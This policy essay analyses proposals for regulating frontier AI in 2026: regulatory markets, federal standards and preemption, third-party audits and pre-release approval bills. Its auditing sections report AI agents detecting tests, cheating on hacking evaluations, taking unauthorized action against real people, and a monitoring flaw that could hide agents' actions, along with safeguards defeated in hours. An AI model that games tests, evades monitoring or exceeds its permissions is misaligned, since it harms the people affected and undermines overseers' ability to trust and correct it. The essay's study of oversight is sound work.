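Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that private regulators write the detailed rules. In what they call a regulatory market, government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to achieve the outcome at the lowest cost, and government withdraws the license of any that fails.

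Competition improves the rules only if government can tell an efficient regulator from a lenient one. Suppose Regulator A requires a month of tests using strings of innocent-looking questions, while Regulator B accepts a week of tests using plainly worded requests. Companies have an obvious reason to choose B. If the harm were common, such as AI models giving bank customers the wrong balance, officials would soon notice more errors among B's clients. But they would learn almost nothing about whose rules were better from a year without a biological attack. They would have to examine the rules and tests directly, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

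Private bodies can also end up setting the standard when their legal role is only to check compliance. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), licensed organizations would assess whether the largest developers' measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Unless government defines "acceptable", each organization would have to decide what it means.

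California has adopted part of the idea. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety and risk. A regulatory market has to require developers to hire one, and SB 813 doesn't. A strict organization may have few clients unless insurers, investors or large customers insist on its approval.

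Newsom's recommendations of November 18, 2026, would add that compulsion. A four-member expert panel that included Hadfield advised him. Random Lengths News reports that the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and that companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would license the verifiers and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose. Regulator B could then no longer attract clients with rules below the state's baseline, although it might still interpret the baseline leniently.

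California's standards would refer to national and international ones, which would save work and make it easier for companies to comply in several places. The state could adopt whatever version is current, but then a private committee could change California's rules without a vote in California. Naming a fixed version would prevent that, but the rule would become outdated.

These are recommendations, and the state would still have to write the baseline. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would probably decide whether to sign them.

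### Two plans for a federal author

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a federal regulator sole authority over the standard. Companies can advise because they have the deepest technical knowledge, but "input is different from authorship". Private verifiers may check compliance but may not write or interpret the rules. Only government can judge whether a company's safety framework is adequate.

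The plan covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks must address weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, a company must explain how it tests its models, why those tests are sufficient and what result would make it act. The regulator sets minimum requirements for these frameworks and regularly updates them, partly by learning from the companies' best safeguards. This could achieve a lot even if the regulator devised no new safeguards, since Stelling and colleagues found that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored well above all its competitors.

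Under one possible rule, the requirements could change but never reduce the public's safety margin. This would stop companies from weakening their promises under pressure, as Anthropic did. But the rule would be hard to apply, because a regulator would find the safety margin as difficult to calculate as Anthropic did. Officials who can't prove that a new test protects the public as well as the old one may keep the old one long after it has stopped being useful.

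*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026, proposes a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each. It doesn't contain the levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would publish them within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

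The document's precedents are the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that works with a particular virus can look up the containment that virus requires. An AI model is harder to classify because its abilities depend on what people connect to it. The virology model may need a higher level once users can link it to laboratory equipment, or once somebody finds a better way to draw information out of it. The agencies would therefore need a quick procedure for moving a model to another level, as well as a description of each level.

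Six months is also ambitious. Europe took longer to produce a code that let companies set their own thresholds. The American agencies have classified knowledge about weapons, which should help most with biological and chemical risks. They have no comparable experience with loss of control.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

If Congress adopts a standard, it also has to decide whether states may demand more. It can set a federal floor, which states can exceed, or a federal ceiling, which prevents them from adding requirements. When federal law overrides state law in this way, it is called preemption.

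The FRONTIER Act, the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would impose a ceiling on state rules in three areas. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California's plan for compulsory verification would be unlikely to survive this clause. On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revision that would keep state laws that protect people more and override weaker ones. By November 26 she had not published the text, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change.

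The case for a ceiling is that developers usually release one model for the whole country, so under a floor the strictest state can in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. States may also make incompatible demands. If two states permit different failure rates, a company can comply with both by meeting the lower one, but it can't comply if one state requires it to publish a test and another requires it to keep the same test secret. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must be unifying and preemptive because a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

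Supporters of a floor worry that a ceiling would make federal mistakes permanent. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The Hugging Face hack lends their argument some support. If Congress had copied California's definition of a reportable incident into a federal ceiling in 2025, California could not have broadened the definition after the hack, but a federal floor would have allowed it to.

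Trahan's revision would require somebody to decide which of two laws protects people more. This is easy if both set a failure rate for the same test, but much harder if a state requires a filter to block 99 percent of dangerous requests and the federal rule requires a safety case. The August framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is similar. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. ARI would resolve ambiguities in favor of the states, at least outside functions that Congress has specifically taken over. That protects stricter state laws, but a company may not know which rule applies until a court decides.

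The harm from a ceiling would depend on who writes the federal standard. If an agency can update it every few months, states have less need to fill gaps. If Congress writes the details into law, a ceiling could leave the whole country waiting for Congress to update them.

### Is the science ready for binding thresholds?

The strongest objection to binding thresholds is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the things they would limit. Khan criticized a proposed federal framework because its most important requirements rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The field still lacks tests for severe risks, measures of loss of control and of AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and a supply of certified assessors. Khan expects filling these gaps to take several years. Ziosi and colleagues, in their 2026 review of open problems, also found no stable scientific consensus and described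 methods for anticipating misuse as immature. A legal threshold based on a poor test could do harm, because companies would work toward the test and the public would trust a model that passed.

The best reply is that companies already use thresholds to decide whether to release their models. If a test is good enough for OpenAI's executives to act on, it is hard to see why a regulator should have to wait for a better one. Without a legal threshold, companies will keep using their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation also says it considered what developers can currently test when it chose its five risk areas.

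This reply is convincing for safeguards that testers can attack directly. If a known string of questions gets past the virology filter half the time, the filter is weak, even if scientists still disagree about other questions. A filter that blocks those questions may still be weak, because an attacker may find another method. A threshold for known attacks can therefore work as a minimum requirement, but meeting it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

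The reply is weaker for loss-of-control risks. A company can count how often a model breaks rules during a test, but nobody knows how low that count must be for the model to be safe to use, or whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere. Any numerical limit written into law now would therefore be a guess. For these risks, regulators could require a safety case now and add measured limits as the tests improve.

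## How can an outsider check that safeguards work?

A safety case for the imagined virology model could run to hundreds of pages, and nearly all of its evidence would come from the company. To check it, an outside assessor can test what the model can do, test whether a safeguard works, or audit whether the company follows its own procedures. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

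In a capability test, assessors switch off the safeguards and measure the model's abilities, perhaps by comparing its laboratory plans with those of trained virologists. If the model is poor at virology, a weak filter does little harm. In a safeguard test, they switch the safeguards back on and try to get dangerous help anyway. In an audit of procedures, they check whether staff ran the tests promised in the company's safety framework and whether executives saw the results before deciding on release. The imagined company could pass such an audit despite its weak filter, because its framework didn't require a test with strings of innocent-looking questions. A company with an excellent filter could fail for skipping a test it had promised.

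### An assessment from start to finish

An assessor first has to agree with the company or a regulator on what to examine, and a narrow scope can produce a finding that is true but misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A company may guard its best-known product well while its staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions. It may change a filter setting after the test, or protect the product but store the model's weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole. The examples are sound, though several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments and so have an interest in seeing more of them.

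What an assessor can check also depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering, and white-box access adds the weights and all of the internal activity. The company may also provide documents, training data or a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Even in a simple test of the filter, an assessor with ordinary access may not be able to tell whether a dangerous request failed because the filter blocked it or because the model was trained to refuse it. An assessor who can turn the filter off can repeat the request to find out.

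Testing should combine known attacks with a search for new ones. Suppose the assessor makes 300 independent attempts with strings of questions, and the filter blocks them all. A filter that misses 1 percent of such strings would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing that, so the result is fairly good evidence that the filter misses fewer than 1 percent. The result is not evidence about methods of attack that the assessor didn't try.

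Assessors can also repeat the company's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its members' practice, reports that this often exposes scoring mistakes or results that depend on small changes in wording. But it would not expose the weak virology filter. A methodology review, the Forum's term for examining whether a test measures the right thing, is more likely to reveal that the strings of questions are missing.

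To audit procedures, an assessor reads release checklists, decision records and past incident reports, then interviews staff to learn whether people work that way. Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI acted properly, that fear would make the next round of interviews less informative.

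The assessor then has to compare the evidence with a standard, which may be a law, industry practice or the company's own framework. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria for frontier models are both generally accepted and detailed enough, so two competent auditors could examine the same filter and disagree about whether it passes. They recommend adopting a rule from financial auditing that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

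The report should state what the assessor examined and left out, the reasoning behind the conclusions, and how much confidence they deserve. The company can correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. Directors, and sometimes regulators, receive the full text, and the public gets a shorter version without the sensitive details. If the assessor found a weakness, someone then has to test the fix. This step is easy to neglect, and in two prominent assessments of 2026 nobody outside the company completed it.

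### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it could establish | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, filters on or off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
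| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Carelessness; a selective choice of favorable results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
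| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

For the virology filter, the main gain at Level 2 is the samples of test logs, which could show what the company never tried. At Level 3, auditors would notice if the company loosened the filter six months later. Level 4 is for cases where even a hostile party must be able to rely on the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

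The paper recommends Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it described Level 3 as very difficult at best and Level 4 as infeasible. The audits that are practical today therefore assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor. That assumption is safer in a voluntary program than under a law with large fines, which give a company more reason to hide problems. A compulsory audit may therefore need a higher level than a voluntary one to give the same confidence.

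The Forum sees a narrower role for outsiders. It lists three uses: confirming the developer's results, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. It argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Under this approach, the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deep their work goes, based on what is likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues also want to keep internal safety work, but they would let auditors choose their own methods, widen the inquiry when something looks wrong, and examine how the company makes decisions.

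The Forum has some reason for caution, because repeating a full set of tests takes time and computing power and may require the company to reveal techniques it wants to keep from rivals. But the third use on its list isn't an independent check. If the company hires outside virologists to help design its filter test, the test may well be better, but those virologists are then poorly placed to judge whether it was good enough.

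### What assessors found in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. In spring 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in capability tests, the model was one of the strongest at hacking that AISI had examined and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

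AISI also tested the safeguards. In about six hours, its testers developed a method that defeated them and drew dangerous answers to every malicious request the testers had prepared, DigitalToday reported. OpenAI then applied a patch, but a configuration problem prevented a final check. The test led OpenAI to address a weakness it might otherwise have missed, but outsiders still had only OpenAI's word that the patch worked.

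METR and Redwood Research got much deeper access during a trial at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they had to use company devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

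An outsider with only the public product could not have found most of this, because customers never see the monitoring system. The trial was about as long as a Level 1 audit but gave the evaluators more access to internal code. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

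METR spent several months at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This capability assessment bears directly on Anthropic's safety policy, because the policy's remaining duties to delay apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. METR concluded in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

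An outsider had given the public a reason to question whether a company was applying its own policy correctly, which rarely happens when the company holds all the evidence. But readers could not fully check the reasoning, because the published version left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

AISI and the US government's CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Because the weights are public, governments can run such tests without the developer's help. They learn what the model can do, but almost nothing about how its developer makes decisions.

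None of these assessors could hold back a model's release. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but this finding was not published until September 28, almost four weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may have known of the result sooner, but customers who started using the model before then did so without this independent assessment.

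### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access can still write a false report. The best evidence on why this happens, and how to prevent it, comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that compared this system with a reformed one.

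The researchers randomly chose which plants would enter the reformed system. Instead of picking its own auditor, each of these plants was randomly assigned one, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund rather than by the plant. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

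Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the reformed system, they reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants also cut their pollution. The trial assigned plants to the new rules at random, so differences between the plants can't easily explain the result. It is less informative about which change mattered most, because it introduced most of the changes together.

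Some of this carries over to AI. The Gujarat auditors had the instruments and skill they needed, but they also had a financial reason to please the plants. An AI auditor has the same reason if a developer can decline to hire it again, and the reason may be even stronger because there are so few developers. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically see a threat to independence when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees. A firm that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and equally for each, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each one. It would also depend on each of them for access to future models.

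Random assignment is harder to copy. If only two teams can competently test for biological risks, a lottery between them changes little, and a lottery among all auditors could send an expert on deception to examine a virology filter. The central fund doesn't need many qualified auditors, though. Even if only one team were qualified, a regulator could pay it with fees collected from every developer and prevent a developer from dismissing it.

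Repeat measurements would work for some AI tests. An agency such as CAISI could rerun a random tenth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. This could catch an auditor who had exaggerated the filter's success, but not one who had overlooked a method of attack. It also wouldn't work for a safety case about loss of control, because there is no true reading to compare with the auditor's opinion. The Gujarat plants also had a reason to clean up, since the reports went to a regulator that could penalize them, whereas under the White House accord the reports go to the company's own directors.

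Most current arrangements resemble the old system in Gujarat. The accord's signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, but they can choose and pay their own. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat results support their argument, since Accenture could lose its other business with Anthropic, as well as its audit fee, if it offended the company.

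Later in October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. These terms are considerably better than those of the OpenAI trial. METR is the only evaluator on Anthropic's top tier. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

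Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and that large banks get rotating teams of examiners. Rotation matters because examiners who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see problems as the staff do. A bank also can't dismiss its examiners, whereas no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR. The same article quotes John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the access exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Krell and Strand can both be right, since the arrangement solves much of the access problem but leaves the evaluators dependent on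 the company's goodwill.

Having government assign auditors would come closest to Gujarat's reformed system. Governor Newsom's advisers suggested that California consider this, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a federal version. Its success would depend on whether government also controlled the auditors' pay and checked their work. Even an assigned auditor has a reason to be lenient if they hope for a later consulting contract from the developer.

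California has so far chosen to register auditors. Under AB 1405, the state must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct AI audits covered by the law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not retaliate against their employees for whistleblowing, or accept an audit if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

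The legislature weakened one of these protections. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids seeking or accepting a job only during the audit, so an auditor could approve the virology filter and ask the company for work as soon as the audit ends. Companies can also still choose and pay their auditors, the practice that did the damage in Gujarat. The registry may deter obvious fraud, and it will show how many auditors there are.

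### What a pass leaves uncertain

At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, specialized nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier models. If a law suddenly required thorough audits of every developer, the audits would have to wait for more assessors or be done by less qualified ones. Fewer still have the necessary security clearance, and an assessor without it may spend weeks testing the filter on the wrong laboratory steps.

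Outside testers also have little time. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and sometimes only days, and that the developer may limit the number of requests or change the model without warning during that time. MeriTalk reported that a bill Representative Gottheimer introduced in November 2026 would give the National Security Agency 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. More time alone may not be enough. AISI found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low score can reflect a limit on computing power as well as the model's ability.

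Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a test environment had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite AISI's precautions against this. In July it reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its results are poor evidence of how it will behave with customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on September 9, likewise warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

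Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can cause harm. During a routine AISI hacking evaluation in 2026, the agents being tested took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident and changed its security. A law that required many more assessors to run such tests would also need rules for containing the models. Otherwise, the assessor with the weakest containment could cause the kind of accident the tests are meant to prevent.

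Finally, an assessor can vouch only for the version tested. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion lapse automatically when the facts behind it change. A pass for the virology filter would then list the model version, the filter's settings and the tools that users could connect, and after a major change to any of them the company would need a new assessment before relying on the result. Minor updates are too frequent for a fresh audit each time, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to invalidate the old result.

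## How would approval before release work?

The assessors who found flaws in OpenAI's safeguards in 2026 could only report them, whereas an approval authority could have kept the models off the market. By December 1, 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills to control dangerous models. Of the main ones, only the American AI Security Act comes close to requiring approval, and it lets a company release its model anyway if the government takes more than 60 days.

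### From application to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete approval procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft types. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Energy Department that would oversee a model from the first plans until after its release.

The procedure starts when a company plans to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company discusses the project informally with the agency, then reports how much computing power it intends to use. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. The agency could also apply the procedure to a slightly smaller model with an unusual design.

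The company then applies for permission to train. It describes the model's design, training data and intended uses, gives a timetable, and explains its safety measures and the security of its data centers. It also predicts the model's abilities at several points during training. A board of independent experts and agency officials checks the application. The predictions matter most, because they determine how much protection the training needs. A company that overestimates the model's abilities pays for security it doesn't need, but it may have to stop training if it underestimates them. If the imagined virology model were among the best in the world a third of the way through training, and still improving quickly, the board could order a pause.

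While the model trains, the agency lists the requirements for its release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The FAA adds special conditions to its standard rules when an aircraft design has unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32. For the virology model, a special condition might cover long series of harmless-looking laboratory questions, provided the agency had thought of them.

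After training, the company runs the experiments and the agency verifies the results. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a document stating how the company may offer the model and which safeguards it must maintain. These conditions give the agency options between full approval and refusal. For example, it could approve the virology model for vetted laboratories but not for the general public until the company repairs the filter.

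A company that the agency turns down needs a way to appeal, usually within the agency first and then to a court. Judges are not well qualified to decide whether a filter is good enough, but they can decide whether the agency applied its own requirements, provided it has written them down.

Approval covers only the version examined, so a major change needs a new review. But if the law counts every adjustment as major, a company can't fix a fault quickly.

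*Certified Safe* calls for requirements that are specific, that a test can show have been met, and that together establish that the model is ready for release. It doesn't propose a list of these requirements, and writing one is the hardest part. It also warns that a company could report false results, or release a different model from the one the agency approved. Repeating the tests on the version that customers use could catch some of these cases.

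The paper's timetable is also out of date. It assumed that a developer releases a new generation of models every one or two years, but Third Way observed in August 2026 that frontier models ship on a timescale of months. An agency might still be reviewing one model when the company finishes the next.

### What makes a system strict or lenient

Two laws could include all of these steps and still lead to different decisions about the same model, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose reviewers spend a month on the virology filter and still can't tell whether it is good enough. The company can't release the model if it has to prove that its safeguards are adequate, but it can if the government has to prove that the model is dangerous. Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive, so the burden of proof could decide more cases than any limit on failure rates.

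What developers have to prove also matters. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The private organizations that assess the largest developers would apply this test. A virology model that helps design vaccines could pass it with a weaker filter than a model with few medical uses. If the test were instead whether disaster is imminent, almost any model that nobody had yet tried to misuse would pass.

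How far companies can trust the result depends partly on who decides. A cabinet secretary can act quickly and see secret intelligence, but may treat the president's friends and opponents differently. Third Way reports that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models followed a call from another company, which had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers similarly capable. A licensed private body would be more independent of the White House, but the developers it judges would pay it.

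A law can also require a judge to agree before the government stops a model, or let the government act first and give the company a hearing afterwards. Requiring a judge's agreement first protects the company from an arbitrary shutdown but delays action in an emergency. If the hearing comes afterwards, a mistaken order harms the company until a judge lifts it.

The last choice is what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, the developer could then release its model, and CAISI could not block the release even if it finished its review on time. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that such a review binds a company only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and least when CAISI is most overloaded.

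Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose each submits a model on the same day to an agency with one qualified team, each review takes 30 days, and companies may release any model the agency hasn't reviewed within 60 days. The team would review two models in time, and the other three companies could release theirs unexamined. Without a deadline, the team would eventually review all five, but the last company would wait 150 days. With three teams, the agency could review every model within 60 days.

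More money would therefore help, whichever default the law sets. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks that even with $100 million, CAISI would mainly be short of experts, because the companies pay them so much more. Khan also suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline would trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

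Another weakness of an agency that cannot block releases is that a company can release its model despite a damning review. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company would have to publish the findings and its response, and could be liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo.

*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to force recalls is "an approval regulator in all but name", since it controls release in practice. This is partly right, because a company that expects officials to withdraw its model will probably consult them before releasing it, as Dean Ball said companies were doing by June 2026. But when the agency is overloaded, companies can still release unexamined models under a recall system, whereas an approval system with no deadline for the agency's decision would keep those models off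 the market.

### The proposals in Congress

The table compares seven proposals as of December 1, 2026. None is law.

| Proposal | Status | Who can stop a model, and why | If government does nothing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | House bill, introduced November 10, 2026 | National Security Agency (NSA); release generally depends on carrying out its recommendations | Company may release when the 30-day review period, or a 30-day extension, runs out | Approval that expires |
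| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | House bill, introduced July 23, 2026 | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk; court review comes later | Company may release | Power to block |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Senate bill, introduced September 29, 2025 | Nobody judges the model, but the company must take part in testing and supply materials | Company may release if it has complied | Neither; compulsory testing |
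| Senate negotiators' draft | No published text as of September 14, 2026 | Government, for certain models it judges unsafe; company can challenge this in court | Not settled | Power to block |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | House bill, introduced July 23, 2026 | Homeland Security Department, after an incident | Model stays in use | Power to block |
| Anthropic's draft | Reported October 16, 2026; not introduced | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, for imminent risk | Company may release | Power to block, with a judge's agreement |
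| Third Way's plan | Think-tank paper, August 20, 2026 | CAISI or a licensed private body, if the model fails its review | Not specified | Approval |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the US Congress by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program. They would have to hand over what the department asks for, which may include a model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who releases a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill as introduced is not an approval system, because it contains no criteria that a model has to meet. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported otherwise, saying the bill would prohibit a model's release until the model met the required safety criteria.

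The department would test the virology model and report on its risks. Even if the report described the weak filter in detail, the company could release the model immediately. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis by a research institute focused on catastrophic AI risks, likewise describes the bill's main requirement as disclosing information. The bill could still lead to an approval requirement later, because within 360 days the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system that includes certification procedures and licensing requirements.

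Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use without asking a court first. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary finds that the danger is too urgent to wait.

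A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. The order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company can't avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can lead to prison.

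These limits would improve on what happened to Anthropic in June, since a company would receive the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also bar officials from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls.

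Court review is the weakest protection. A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but until the order is final, the courts can hear little except a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary issued a provisional order and lifted it after nineteen days, the length of the June shutdown, no judge would review the evidence for it.

The bill also does more to find dangers at the largest companies than at smaller ones. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed private organization. That organization would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A smaller company could receive the same emergency order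 but would have no such assessor to report a risk. Third Way points out that even at the largest companies, nobody has to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would apply even later. It would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems and to report incidents within 15 days, after which the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, a newly released model would not be covered, however dangerous.

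The Senate draft is the hardest to assess. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. A duty of care could matter even if officials never blocked a model, but its effect would depend on who could sue and what a company had to show in its defense.

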